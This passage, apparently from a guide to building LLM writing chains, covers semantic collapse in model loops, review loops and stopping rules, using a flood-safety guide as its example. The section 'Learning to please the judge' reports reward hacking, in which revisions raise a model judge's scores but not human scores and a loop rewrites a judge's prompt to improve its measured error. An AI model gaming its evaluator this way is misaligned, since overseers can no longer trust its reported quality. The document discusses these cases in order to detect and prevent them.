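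Programs scored every version on toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. To find an attractor, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value $p_{50}$ from its starting value $p_0$:

$$p_{50} = I + s\,p_0$$

If the slope $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value, which is the attractor's position:

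$$\ell = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

The attractor's strength is $1-|s|$. For example, if difficulty is measured in years of schooling and $I$ is 8 and $s$ is 0.2, the attractor is at 10 years and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at 20 years ends near 12, and one that starts at 5 ends near 9.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its scores quickly fell to almost zero. Texts converged most when the instruction was "continue", less with "take inspiration", and least with "rephrase", so instructions that gave the model more freedom made the texts more alike. A higher temperature didn't weaken the attractors, and it seemed to strengthen them for the two stricter instructions. The end points also differed by model, as GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average and GPT-4o mini made them longer.

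Drafting section 6 of the flood guide from an outline and notes is more like continuing a text than rephrasing one, so the stronger pull of continuation applies here. But the models are old, and the four properties describe tone and form, not the range of ideas.

### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured meaning directly in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They put three copies of a model in a conversation with no topic, task or roles. They told each copy in its prompt, "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." Each call received the recent conversation and some older passages found by search, but nothing from outside. They ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models. The most recent were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the others were DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini.

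The researchers turned every block of ten rounds into a vector that represents its meaning. A vector works like an arrow, and two texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine distance measures the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$d = 1 - \cos\theta$$

The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Two other models, given only the texts, rated the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks, and their ratings mostly agreed with the distances.

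The last 500 rounds were at an average distance of 0.192 from the first ten, an angle of about 36 degrees. Separate conversations with the same model also stayed fairly close to one another. The vocabulary kept growing, so measuring variety by the number of different words would not have revealed a problem. Even in the last 200 rounds, new words appeared about twice as often as they would have if the model had drawn words at random from the same conversation.

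"Collapse" is a strong word for this result. The low distance shows that the conversations didn't go far, which isn't the same as narrowing. A direct measure of variety, which runs from 0.1 to 1, fell only from an average of 0.72 in the first third of a conversation to 0.70 in the last. A separate analysis based on word counts gives clearer evidence of narrowing. The effective number of topics in a block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

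People ranged more widely than models in a comparison by Kong and colleagues, who took six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and had four models discuss them at the same length. The average distance from the opening passage was 0.507 for the people and 0.367 for the models, and the people ranged further on all six questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four models, had the lowest average, at 0.282. A Reddit thread has many more than three contributors, but adjusting for their number reduced the gap only from 0.140 to 0.126. The contributors had also led different lives, and no adjustment can remove that difference.

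### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

The team then tried 13 kinds of change, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds. Several resemble what a programmer might try in a writing chain:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise the temperature from 0 to 2 | Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and much of the text was nonsense |
| Tell the models to avoid earlier topics and styles | Gains for some models only |
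| Have each call think of three new topics and pick the one least like the past | No reliable gain |
| Give each copy its own personality, or a famous scholar's biography | No reliable gain |
| Mix three different models | No reliable gain |
| Remove the long-term memory | More different words, less variety of meaning |
| Add unrelated text every 30 rounds without storing it | Short detours, then a return |
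| Train a model to differ from what came before | Conversations differed more from one another, because each produced its own kind of nonsense |

The other changes, such as allowing longer replies or using more copies of the model, did no better. Most conditions had only three conversations per model and the statistical test was strict, so the results are stronger evidence against a complete fix than against a moderate benefit, which could have gone unnoticed.

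Kong and colleagues also cast doubt on two explanations for the narrowing. One is that models agree with each other too readily. The researchers reduced a small Llama model's bias towards agreement by 58 per cent, but its conversations stayed just as narrow. The other is safety training, but two models that hobbyists had adapted to refuse fewer requests behaved the same way. A single model talking to itself also levelled off, so the effect can occur without a group.

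Kong and colleagues suspect that text already in the context makes similar text more likely, and that this new text then joins the context and strengthens the effect. In their transcripts, the common words of the early rounds survived while the rare ones faded. The effect resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with wrong answers. In the extreme case, a model gets stuck repeating one sentence within a single call. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes a method that raised the share of texts avoiding such failures from 8 to 56 per cent at one temperature setting. The method changes the model's internal state as it writes, so people who can only send requests to a model cannot use it.

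### What carries over to documents

These conversations had no goal, and Phi-4 spent much of its time on feedback, clarity, engagement and similar subjects, as an assistant might when it has no user to help. The flood guide's outline gives every section its own subject, and the chain makes 27 calls rather than thousands. The guide should also stay near its starting point to some extent, because a section 8 as far from floods as possible would be useless even though it would score well on distance.

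The finding matters more for whatever the outline leaves open, such as the examples, the order of points within a section and which problems the guide covers. Even single calls produce a narrow range of these. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared maths questions and essay feedback written by models and by people. The models' texts were 78 per cent more similar to one another in wording than the human texts were, and 51 per cent more similar in meaning. The models' questions also required fewer kinds of mathematical work from students.

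According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), researchers most often attribute this kind of sameness to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That doesn't contradict the result for the two adapted models, because training may explain why separate answers look alike, while feedback through the context may explain why one long conversation keeps to the ideas it began with. Both effects can occur in a writing chain.

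A simple test for the first kind of narrowing is to run the planning call five times on the same request and compare the outlines. If all five have nearly the same headings, the model is filling the gaps in the request with its usual answer, and the drafting calls will probably do the same. A reader can check for the second kind by comparing the first and last paragraphs of all eight sections.

### Loops that settle and loops that wander

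Two studies treat a loop of calls as a point moving through a space of meanings, with each output as one position, and examine whether the point stops moving. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model did two runs, each with a different instruction. Both runs started from the same sentence, about music connecting people across cultures, and the model rewrote it 50 times in each.

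The first instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural and fluent while preserving its meaning. Each version had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 to the one before, where 1 means identical. Similarity to the original settled near 0.75, and after about 20 steps the versions stayed in one small region. The second instruction was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Similarity between successive versions was mostly 0.2 to 0.6, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and the loop never settled.

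Tacheny's experiment shows that the instruction can affect whether a loop converges. Tacheny also concludes that the model doesn't determine this, but the experiment can't establish that because it tested only one model. It also used only one starting sentence. The loop that didn't converge produced a series of contradictions, and few documents need that kind of variety.

Rephrasing settled in Tacheny's study, although it had the weakest attractors in the telephone game. Tacheny tested whether one text stops changing, while Perez and colleagues tested whether different texts become alike. A rephrasing loop can settle close to its starting text, so 20 different texts can remain different. This suggests that light rewording late in the chain is less likely to reduce variety than open-ended drafting early on, though it can still introduce factual errors.

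### What it takes to move a loop for good

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much new text it takes to change a loop's course. GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps, and at one step the program inserted a passage that fitted the text but led in a different direction. The study grouped the results by meaning and checked which group each run ended in.

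With no insertion, 35 per cent of paired runs ended in different groups, purely through chance in the choice of words. Inserting about 40 tokens, or 30 words, was enough to raise the figure to half. Larger insertions raised it to about 67 per cent, so the insertions themselves added at most 32 percentage points. Someone who adds a source to a writing chain and gets a different document therefore can't be sure that the source caused the change, because a second run without it might have differed as well.

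A lasting change needed more inserted text and a longer memory. When the loop kept only its last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved it out of its original group and kept it out in about 36 per cent of runs. The inserted passage had dropped out of the context well before the end of the run. When the loop kept all its text, the change lasted in 50 per cent of runs with about 400 inserted tokens and in 75 to 80 per cent with 1,500. At the largest sizes, a mixture of different passages worked better than one repeated passage.

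In Kaplanski's tests, unrelated text had little effect beyond chance. This may explain why the insertions by Kong and colleagues failed, since their text was unrelated to the conversation and the models didn't retain it in memory. The comparison is loose because Kaplanski tested older OpenAI models in much shorter loops. Also, a text that leaves its original group isn't necessarily better.

### Remedies for a chain that writes documents

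Five remedies are available to someone who can change the harness but not the model. None has a direct test on long documents.

| Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Collect many ideas before developing any | Good results on product ideas |
| Vary the starting material | Good results on lists, mixed results elsewhere |
| Use different models | Tested, with little benefit |
| Add new sources at set points | Plausible, with indirect support |
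| Let a person choose among options | Plausible, untested |

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model to reason step by step before proposing ideas for new products made it less likely to fixate on its first ones. Combining this with a strategy aimed at a different cause of sameness produced more varied ideas than people did. Combining two strategies aimed at the same cause added computation but no further variety.

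This seems to conflict with the failure of the three-topics prompt in the long conversations. The difference may be that each call there had the earlier conversation in its context when it generated topics. In a chain, the harness can collect ideas before there is a draft to copy, using separate calls whose prompts don't include each other's answers.

Varied starting material can make the outputs of those calls differ more. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) found that putting random concepts in the prompt made several models' answers to list questions more varied. Tan and colleagues tried prompts and training meant to increase diversity, but these mostly changed the surface of the texts, and the range of teaching methods stayed narrow. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several ways to increase variety in ten models that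 drew their analogies from a few familiar fields. The gains were limited, depended on the model and often came with worse analogies.

Switching models adds less variety than one might expect. In *IDEAFix* (2026), certain briefs and keywords made individual ideas more original, but models from different companies still proposed similar solutions, most of them digital products. A second model may still be useful as a reviewer, for reasons other than variety.

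Adding new sources is the most obvious way to open a closed loop, but Kong and colleagues leave its effect for later study. The insertion experiment suggests that the source should be relevant, that several different sources should work better than one repeated, and that later calls need to keep seeing what the source contributed. But supplying sources isn't enough. *DIVERGE* (2026) found that systems that retrieve documents to answer open-ended questions underuse the variety in those documents. It is safer to have one call list what each source contains that the outline lacks, and to put that list in the state file.

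Asking a person to choose has a similar weakness, because someone given five versions of the same outline can only pick one of them. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models for creative support came up with ideas more similar to one another's than people working alone did. It therefore seems better to ask the person to add something before they choose. Learning that half the town rents changed the flood guide more than choosing among five outlines for homeowners could have.

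For the flood guide, the harness could make 12 separate calls before the outline. Each would receive the goal statement and a different short passage, such as a page of the emergency plan, the bus timetable, a tenancy agreement or a resident's account of an earlier flood. Each would list problems the passage suggests for someone in the town. With about 250 words in and 200 out per call, all 12 calls together cost about 20 cents at Claude Fable 5's prices. The tenancy agreement might raise the question of who stores a tenant's furniture during repairs, and the timetable might show that no bus runs after 7 p.m. A person, or a call instructed to keep the least common useful items, then chooses what goes into the outline.

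### When sameness is useful

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* points out that whether variety is desirable depends on the task. Most creative work benefits from it, but a manual needs a lot of consistency. If section 2 calls the signal to leave "the second alert", section 6 shouldn't call it "the evacuation signal". Readers also find instructions faster when every section has the same layout, and two runs of the chain should give the same advice about when to leave.

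The flood guide therefore needs to cover varied situations and handle them consistently. The harness can collect a wide range of situations before the outline, then fix the terms, layout and safety rules for every later call. In a novel, names and past events have to stay fixed, but the structure of the chapters should vary. If all 18 chapters open with the weather and end on a quiet realisation, that is a fault, even if each would pass a review by itself.

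Fixing choices early is risky because the chain repeats the poor ones too. When a sample section serves as a model for the rest, later sections copy its sentence rhythm and kind of example as well as its layout, much as the phrase about museum quality pushed web designs towards one look. If the sample is about a family with a car, the harness should pass on only its headings and list of terms, so that later sections don't copy the family.

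## Reviewing, revising and deciding when to stop

Most chains put each drafted section through a review loop. A reviewer lists faults, a revision call acts on the list, and the harness either sends the new version back for review or ends the loop. The chain's builder has to choose the reviewer and the stopping rule.

| Reviewer | What it might report about section 6 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
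| The model that wrote the draft | "The paragraph on pets is unclear" | It may approve its own mistakes |
| A separate evaluator | A reader without a car can't tell when to set out | It can be lenient, or never satisfied |
| Several evaluators that vote | Four of five prefer the earlier version | They can share a blind spot |
| A program | The section is 280 words too long, and one phone number isn't in the emergency plan | It can't judge whether the advice is clear |

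### Reviewing without outside feedback

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 34 models could improve their own answers to 1,000 problems, including essay questions in law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and an answer had to meet them all to pass. Models that had to find their own faults hardly improved over five turns. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from 29.5 to 31.3 per cent of answers passing. When the program gave the models the items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7 to 98.4 per cent.

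Most of the difficulty was in finding the faults. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist but no verdict on its answer, it reached 75.8 per cent. The feedback came from the same list the researchers used for marking, so the setup itself accounts for some of the gain. Even so, a model reviewing section 6 will probably do much better with the guideposts in its context than with an instruction to "improve this".

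Results on other tasks are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction improved complex reasoning even without outside sources, but did so more consistently with them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that repeated self-revision stopped helping immediately, and recommends using the computation for independent attempts or outside checks instead.

The most relevant test for documents is Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven models each chose a question, analysed a dataset and wrote a short paper. A grader marked the project against 26 criteria, and the writer revised it twice. For comparison, the writers also revised twice without feedback, and worked in one long session with the same total budget. These are the average final scores, in per cent, from the six models other than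 the writer:

| Writer | Two revisions with feedback | Two revisions without | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87 | 78 | 85 |
| All seven models | 73 | 65 | 63 |

Feedback barely helped the two strongest writers, but their first versions already scored about 90 per cent, so they had little room to improve. GPT-6 Luna gained 9 points from feedback and nearly as much from a single long session. Some of the apparent benefit of a review loop therefore comes from doing more work. The writers could also run their own code and see the errors, whereas a call that drafts prose has no similar check.

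Feedback from a weak grader generally didn't help a strong writer. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to half the submissions it graded, which left the writers with little to act on.

### Favouring one's own text

In Alexander's experiment, models marked their own final projects about 9 points higher on average than the other graders did, but Claude Haiku 4.5 marked itself 37 points higher and Claude Opus 5.5 marked itself 7 points lower. Some of this variation comes from how strict or lenient each model is in general, because the models that overrated themselves also tended to grade everyone else generously.

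*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research showing that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. A second Claude model reviewing a Claude draft may therefore be less independent than it looks. The paper warns, however, that a simple comparison can make better writing look like bias.

A model that favours its own text may still accept corrections to it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) offered models fixes to their own drafts that a check had already shown to be good. The models rejected 15.3 per cent of these fixes, while other models rejected 20.4 per cent of the same fixes, a difference that could be due to chance. So it seems reasonable to let the model that wrote section 6 revise it from a specific list of faults, as long as another model marks the result.

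### Anthropic's evaluator

The engineer who built Anthropic's three-agent harness found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre to a person. The problem was worst in subjective tasks such as design. A separate evaluator still tended to be generous to text and code from a model, but the engineer found it much easier to make that evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

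The engineer had to revise the evaluator's prompt several times to make it sceptical. In early runs, the evaluator identified real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgements a person would have made differently, and rewrote the prompt to address them. For the design experiment, the engineer also gave it examples with detailed scores, which kept its scoring from drifting between rounds. The evaluator still missed some faults in less prominent features.

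A builder can do the same with the flood guide by reviewing two or three sections by hand and comparing the results with the evaluator's. If the evaluator writes "the departure time is slightly ambiguous, but most readers will understand", the prompt needs a rule that any doubt about when to leave is a serious fault. The builder can also have one call list the faults and a program apply the pass mark, so that the call can't pass a section despite the faults it listed. Anthropic's harness worked partly this way, failing a stage if any criterion fell below its threshold.

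The design experiment ran for 5 to 15 rounds per page. Scores rose and then levelled off, while the designs became more complex. Later versions were usually better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle. In one run, a website for an invented Dutch art museum was polished but predictable after nine rounds, and in the tenth the generator replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. Stopping when scores levelled off could have missed that idea, the best of the run. This is less likely to matter for a safety guide, where a complete change of form in round ten would mostly be unhelpful.

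### Removing parts on a newer model

The harness was slow and expensive, so the engineer tried to simplify it. Removing many parts at once made the results worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time and examined the effect.

The division into stages was removed first. Claude Opus 4.5 had needed it to stay coherent, but Opus 4.6 worked on a program for more than two hours without it. The planner and the evaluator stayed, but the evaluator reviewed the work once at the end instead of after every stage.

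The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for only when the task exceeds what the model does reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught significant faults throughout the work. Opus 4.6 could do many of the same tasks reliably by itself, and for those the evaluator only added cost, but it still found missing features in the hardest parts of a build.

This is one engineer's judgement, but Alexander's results are consistent with it, since feedback helped the weaker writers most. The judgement applies to parts of a document as well as to whole tasks. A strong model probably needs no reviewer to write a clear list of supplies for section 5. Checking that sections 2, 6 and 7 agree about the alerts is harder for a drafting call, which hasn't been given all three. When a new model comes out, the builder can run the chain on a few old requests with and without each review and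 have a person compare the results without knowing which is which.

### Counting and voting

Even with exact feedback from a program, some models often fail to correct a draft. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models short writing tasks with countable requirements, such as an exact number of words or a set of words to avoid. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0, but the weakest model succeeded in only 17.4. Model size did not reliably predict success, as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did better than Qwen3 with 32 billion.

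Failed runs often returned to an exact copy of an earlier draft, and a model that had repeated itself was less likely to recover. A harness can easily check whether a revised section exactly matches an earlier version. If it does, another round with the same prompt probably won't help, and it makes more sense to try another model or report the fault to a person.

Using several evaluators can reduce the effect of one erratic judge. Alexander had seven models grade the same first submissions. The strictest and most generous graders' average marks for the same writer differed by 28 points. But apart from the erratic Haiku 4.5, the graders largely agreed on which submissions were better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. This suggests asking a panel to choose between two versions instead of averaging its marks. The submissions ranged from excellent to broken, though, and two successive versions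 of section 6 will be much harder to rank.

Voting can't remove an error that all the judges share. It can also encourage the sameness described in the previous section if every writer adopts the panel's favourite version. *LLM Review* (2026) tries to limit this sameness in fiction. Several agents write their own stories and comment on one another's first drafts, but none sees the others' revisions.

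### autonovel, a novel revised by scores

Nous Research's novel *The Second Son of the House of Bells* came from a chain called autonovel, which relies on a model's marks at almost every step. spokes-wiki's *autonovel*, a summary of the project, describes the loop:

1. **Foundation.** The chain writes the fictional world, characters, outline and a description of the narrative voice, and redoes them until they score above 7.5 out of 10.
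2. **First draft.** It writes the chapters in order, keeps any that score above 6.0 and retries the rest.
3. **Revision.** One call looks for text to cut, a panel of simulated readers comments, another call turns the comments into a brief, and the chapter is rewritten. This repeats until the scores level off.
4. **Whole-manuscript review.** Claude Opus reads the full book as a literary critic and as a professor of fiction, and revision continues until the major problems are gone.

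A simple program also searches the text for banned words and clichés. The published novel has 79,456 words in 19 chapters and went through six rounds of automated revision and six of whole-manuscript review.

The lower mark for chapters makes sense. Every chapter depends on the foundation, so a weakness there is hard to fix later, while a mediocre chapter can still be revised up to 12 times.

tchr-dev's *autonovel*, a version of the chain for Claude Code, shows some of the details. The panel has four members (an editor, a genre reader, a writer and a first-time reader), but all four run on the same kind of model and read a summary of the book. They can comment on the plot but not on the prose. The professor labels each criticism by severity, and the last phase ends when no major criticism remains without qualification. The loop's length therefore depends on how one model uses the word "major".

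*A Pipeline Is Not a Storyform* (2026), by Dramatica, a company that sells a rival story tool, argues that autonovel optimises for "publishability, not for narrative truth". Dramatica says the evaluator can score pacing, prose and the rules of the magic, but nothing in the chain represents what the story is meant to convey, so the reviews are cosmetic. In its view, the four simulated readers only add reactions to the surface of the finished text.

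That argument depends partly on the company's own theory, in which every complete story has four specific threads. Dramatica's other complaint, that the project's files are inconsistent about the book's length, doesn't depend on that theory. The book has 19 chapters in two files, 23 chapters and 79,799 words in the summary, and 24 chapters and 72,422 words in the prompt for the reader panel. This may be harmless, since the chain merged 24 chapters into 19 and some files could be left over from earlier stages. But if the panel did read an outdated summary, its comments and the resulting revisions were based on an old version of the book. A harness can prevent this by labelling every summary and review with the version it describes and rejecting any that don't match the current draft.

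### What a score of 7.5 means

A threshold such as 7.5 has no fixed meaning when a model gives the marks. The 28-point gap between Alexander's graders would be 2.8 points on a ten-point scale, so one model's 7.5 would be another's 4.7. The threshold can also become stricter or more lenient when the provider updates the judge.

The marks also vary when the same model grades the same project again. Three gradings of a project differed by almost 4 points out of 100 on average. About half the score changes in the last round of revision were smaller than the grader's own variation.

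Retries turn this variation into a loophole. Suppose a chapter deserves 5.7, and its marks vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.3. It has about a 16 per cent chance of scoring above 6.0. If the harness keeps replacing it with equally weak chapters, the chance that one of them passes within five attempts is

$$1 - 0.84^5 \approx 0.58$$

The log then shows four failures and a success, which looks like improvement. Grading the passing chapter a second time would catch most of these cases.

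A document may also score well despite serious faults. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, and only the use of simulated data reduced the marks substantially. A builder can run this test on the flood guide before trusting any threshold. If the evaluator gives section 6 an 8.1, and still gives it an 8.0 after someone changes "second alert" to "third alert", the score mostly measures style.

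### Learning to please the judge

A model that repeatedly revises its writing for the same judge can score higher without writing better. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays for five rounds, with a second copy of the model as judge. People scored the versions by the same criteria, and no one saw more than one version of an essay. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the human readers.

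When GPT-3.5 marked each essay without the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so having a model do the marking doesn't by itself explain the gap between model and human scores. That gap was clear when the writer and the judge had the same number of earlier rounds in their contexts, but too small to be significant when the numbers differed. It was also smaller with GPT-4. Both models are old, but the evaluator should still start each round with a fresh context, since this takes no extra effort. The context should contain the current version, the goal statement and the guideposts, with no record of earlier praise or arguments.

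A loop is more likely to improve its score without improving the work when it can change the judge itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to those of experts. One rewrite replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the harness recorded each missing rating as 3 out of 5. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the experts' average than the judge's real ratings had been, so the harness adopted the placeholder.

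Wahi's remedy is to treat the judge as an adviser. A program makes the checks that need no judgement, and its rejection overrides the judge's approval. In the flood guide, a section with a phone number that isn't in the emergency plan should fail even if the judge gives it a 9. A missing or unreadable score should also count as a failure, not as an average score.

Wahi also plants test cases that no system can pass without cheating, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Section 6 already contains one, since a draft with no invented details has to leave the bus pick-up point blank and so fails guidepost 3. If a draft passes every guidepost, either a drafting call invented a pick-up point or the evaluator didn't check.

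### Five stopping rules and five versions

Most of the improvement comes early. In Alexander's experiment, the first revision added 13 points on average and the second added 5. *HLER* (2026), a system that writes economics papers, reports average reviewer scores of 4.8 for the first draft, 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 at the end. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores rose slowly after the third round. Models gave all these scores, so they may overstate the gains, especially the later ones.

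Suppose the whole flood guide goes through the loop, with the invented results below. A fault is serious if it violates any of the first three guideposts, but marked blanks don't count as serious faults.

| Version | Score | Serious faults | Words | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 3 | 12,000 | $1.50 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 2 | 12,500 | $3.00 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 1 | 12,900 | $4.50 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0 | 13,200 | $6.00 |
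| 5 | 8.2 | 1 | 14,100 | $7.50 |

Version 5 reads best, but in making section 7 more reassuring, the last revision told readers that they could go home once the rain stopped. That breaks guidepost 1, because the all-clear may come much later. Five common stopping rules each return a different version:

| Rule | Version returned | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a score of 7.0 | 1 | Three serious faults remain |
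| Stop when the score doesn't rise, and keep the best so far | 2 | A fall of 0.1 may be noise |
| Stop before spending more than $5 | 3 | The price decides, not the text |
| Stop when no serious fault is left | 4 | The evaluator may have missed one |
| Always run five rounds | 5 | The last round did harm |

If a draft still has unmet requirements after five rounds, *Writer-R1* (2026) returns the highest-scoring of all the versions it has kept. This protects against a last round that lowers the score, but not against a fault that the score doesn't reflect. Here it would return version 5, which has such a fault.

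### Stopping too early

*Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025), which revises scripts, counts a change as an improvement only if the score rises by at least 1.0 point. This keeps small random changes in the score from prolonging the loop. The flood guide's largest gain was 0.8, so the same margin would have ended its loop after version 2 with two serious faults still in the text. The margin has to suit the judge, and a builder can estimate it by having the judge score one unchanged version several times.

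Another approach is to stop when the text stops changing, whatever its score. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 polish 50 scientific abstracts ten times each. Their rule requires two successive rewrites that each change less than 2 per cent of the text and alter its length by less than 3 per cent. Every abstract met it, usually within the first few rewrites. The rule suits a final polish, but it shows only that the model has run out of changes to make, so the text may still contain errors such as a wrong departure time.

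*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared several rules for when to stop revising, applying them to the same drafts. A small model wrote up to six drafts of an answer to each of 60 questions. Ending revision once the meaning had largely stopped changing between drafts saved 38 per cent of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. A rule that consulted a judge every round used more than twice as many tokens as writing all six drafts. Keeping the first draft got the highest average score of any practical rule, 0.700 compared with 0.670 for the sixth draft.

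Choosing each question's best draft with hindsight would have raised the average to 0.785. Some of that gain is luck, because the same noisy marks were used to choose the best drafts and to measure them. The answers were also short, and a first draft of a 12,000-word guide has far more to fix. Still, the result suggests that a harness may gain more from choosing well among its drafts than from stopping at the right moment.

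### Never stopping and overworked prose

A loop that stops only when the critic approves the draft may never end. In Shrivastava's test, this rule saved no rounds. In *CoBG* (2026), which revises board-game rulebooks, the critic found flaws in 144 of 207 rulebooks, and only 13 of those had none left when the loop ended.

The loop in *CoBG* accepts a revision only if the critic prefers it to the current version, and otherwise stops. This rule ended 61 of the 144 runs. About 70 others ran until they reached a fixed limit on rounds, so a loop like this also needs a limit. Readers compared the first and final rulebooks for 50 games with accepted revisions, and a majority preferred the final one for 37 of the games. That is good evidence for revising, but not for the stopping rule, because the readers didn't see rulebooks from a loop that accepted every change.

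A revision loop that runs too long usually makes the text longer. In Alexander's experiment, the median paper grew from about 3,600 to 4,300 words over two revisions. *GIER* (2025), which had models revise answers to fill gaps, found that most gains came in the first three rounds. On questions about privacy policies, the answers included more of the relevant sentences with each round, but also more irrelevant ones.

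Each review of a prose draft adds something small, such as a qualification, a second example or an answer to an objection no reader would raise. After five rounds, "Leave at the second alert" can become "While individual circumstances vary, residents should generally plan to leave at the second alert." When this happens, the word count rises, the score stays flat and later reviews undo changes made by earlier ones. To counter this, autonovel uses a call that must find 500 words to cut. For a guide, it is simpler to set a word limit for each section and allow the reviewer to answer "no change needed."

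For the flood guide, a combination of rules is safer than any one of them. Each section gets at most three revisions, and the loop ends as soon as a version qualifies. A version qualifies only if it passes the program's checks and a fresh evaluator finds no serious fault. Later requests for polish go to a separate call, and the harness keeps the polished version only if it still qualifies and a second model prefers it regardless of which version is shown first. If no version qualifies after three revisions, the harness gives the person the version with the fewest serious faults, along with a list of those faults. No experiment has tested this combination on long documents, and the limit of three is a guess based on how quickly the gains from revision shrink.

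## Checking the finished document and finding the stage at fault

By the time the chain stops, the flood guide has passed its own reviews. Before the town prints it, someone outside the chain should judge the whole guide, and if they find a serious fault, work out which of the 27 calls to change. There is no correct guide to compare it with, but there are four common ways to judge one:

| Method | What it catches | Main weakness |
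|---|---|---|
| An expert with a rubric | Dangerous or shallow advice | It takes hours of an expert's time |
| A check of each claim against its source | Invented and distorted facts | It misses bad advice and missing topics |
| Readers who don't know who wrote the text | Advice that people can't follow | They rarely notice a false figure |
| A model judge | Large differences in quality | It often disagrees with experts |

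A rubric is a list of criteria with a description of what each score means. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had former management consultants score reports from 0 to 3 on data, reasoning, relevance, execution and format. Each report also had to pass about 15 yes-or-no checks. A report was acceptable only if it had no zeros, averaged at least 2.5 and passed at least 80 per cent of the checks. Because a single zero fails a report, good formatting can't make up for invented data. But expert grading is slow. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial reports, puts it at tens of hours per expert for a single report.

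Checking claims is more mechanical. A program splits the text into single statements and searches the sources for a passage that supports each one. The method works best on a guide with few statements, because false alarms add up. Suppose the flood guide makes 400 factual claims, 20 of them false, and the checker is right 90 per cent of the time. It flags 18 of the false claims, but also 38 true ones, so a person has to look at 56 claims to find the 18.

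Readers judge a text more fairly when they don't know where it came from. In the benchmark GDPval, as Asthana and colleagues describe it, people compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. The town could compare the new guide with an old council leaflet in the same way. It would be even more useful to give each reader a task, such as saying when they would leave and by which road, and count the wrong answers.

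### How often model judges agree with experts

A model judge costs a few cents, so most builders will want to use one. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested seven models on documents averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, surveys and stories. Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the judges matched the experts' verdicts 56.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing which of two documents is better.

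The best combination reached 67.4 per cent agreement, but that judge also had reference material such as a correct answer or an expert's report. The best judge with only a rubric, which is all a judge of the flood guide would have, reached 61.6 per cent. Rubrics raised average agreement from 54.8 to 70.8 per cent on one set of research reports but lowered it on medical reviews.

Many judges were sensitive to the order of the texts they compared. When Chen and colleagues swapped two stories, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its earlier verdict in 78.7 per cent of cases, and Kimi K2.6 in 10.6 per cent. Judges also overrated long, broad answers. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the direction of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly about simulation software, with only a few sentences on the uncertain direction. Qwen3-Max scored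 it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

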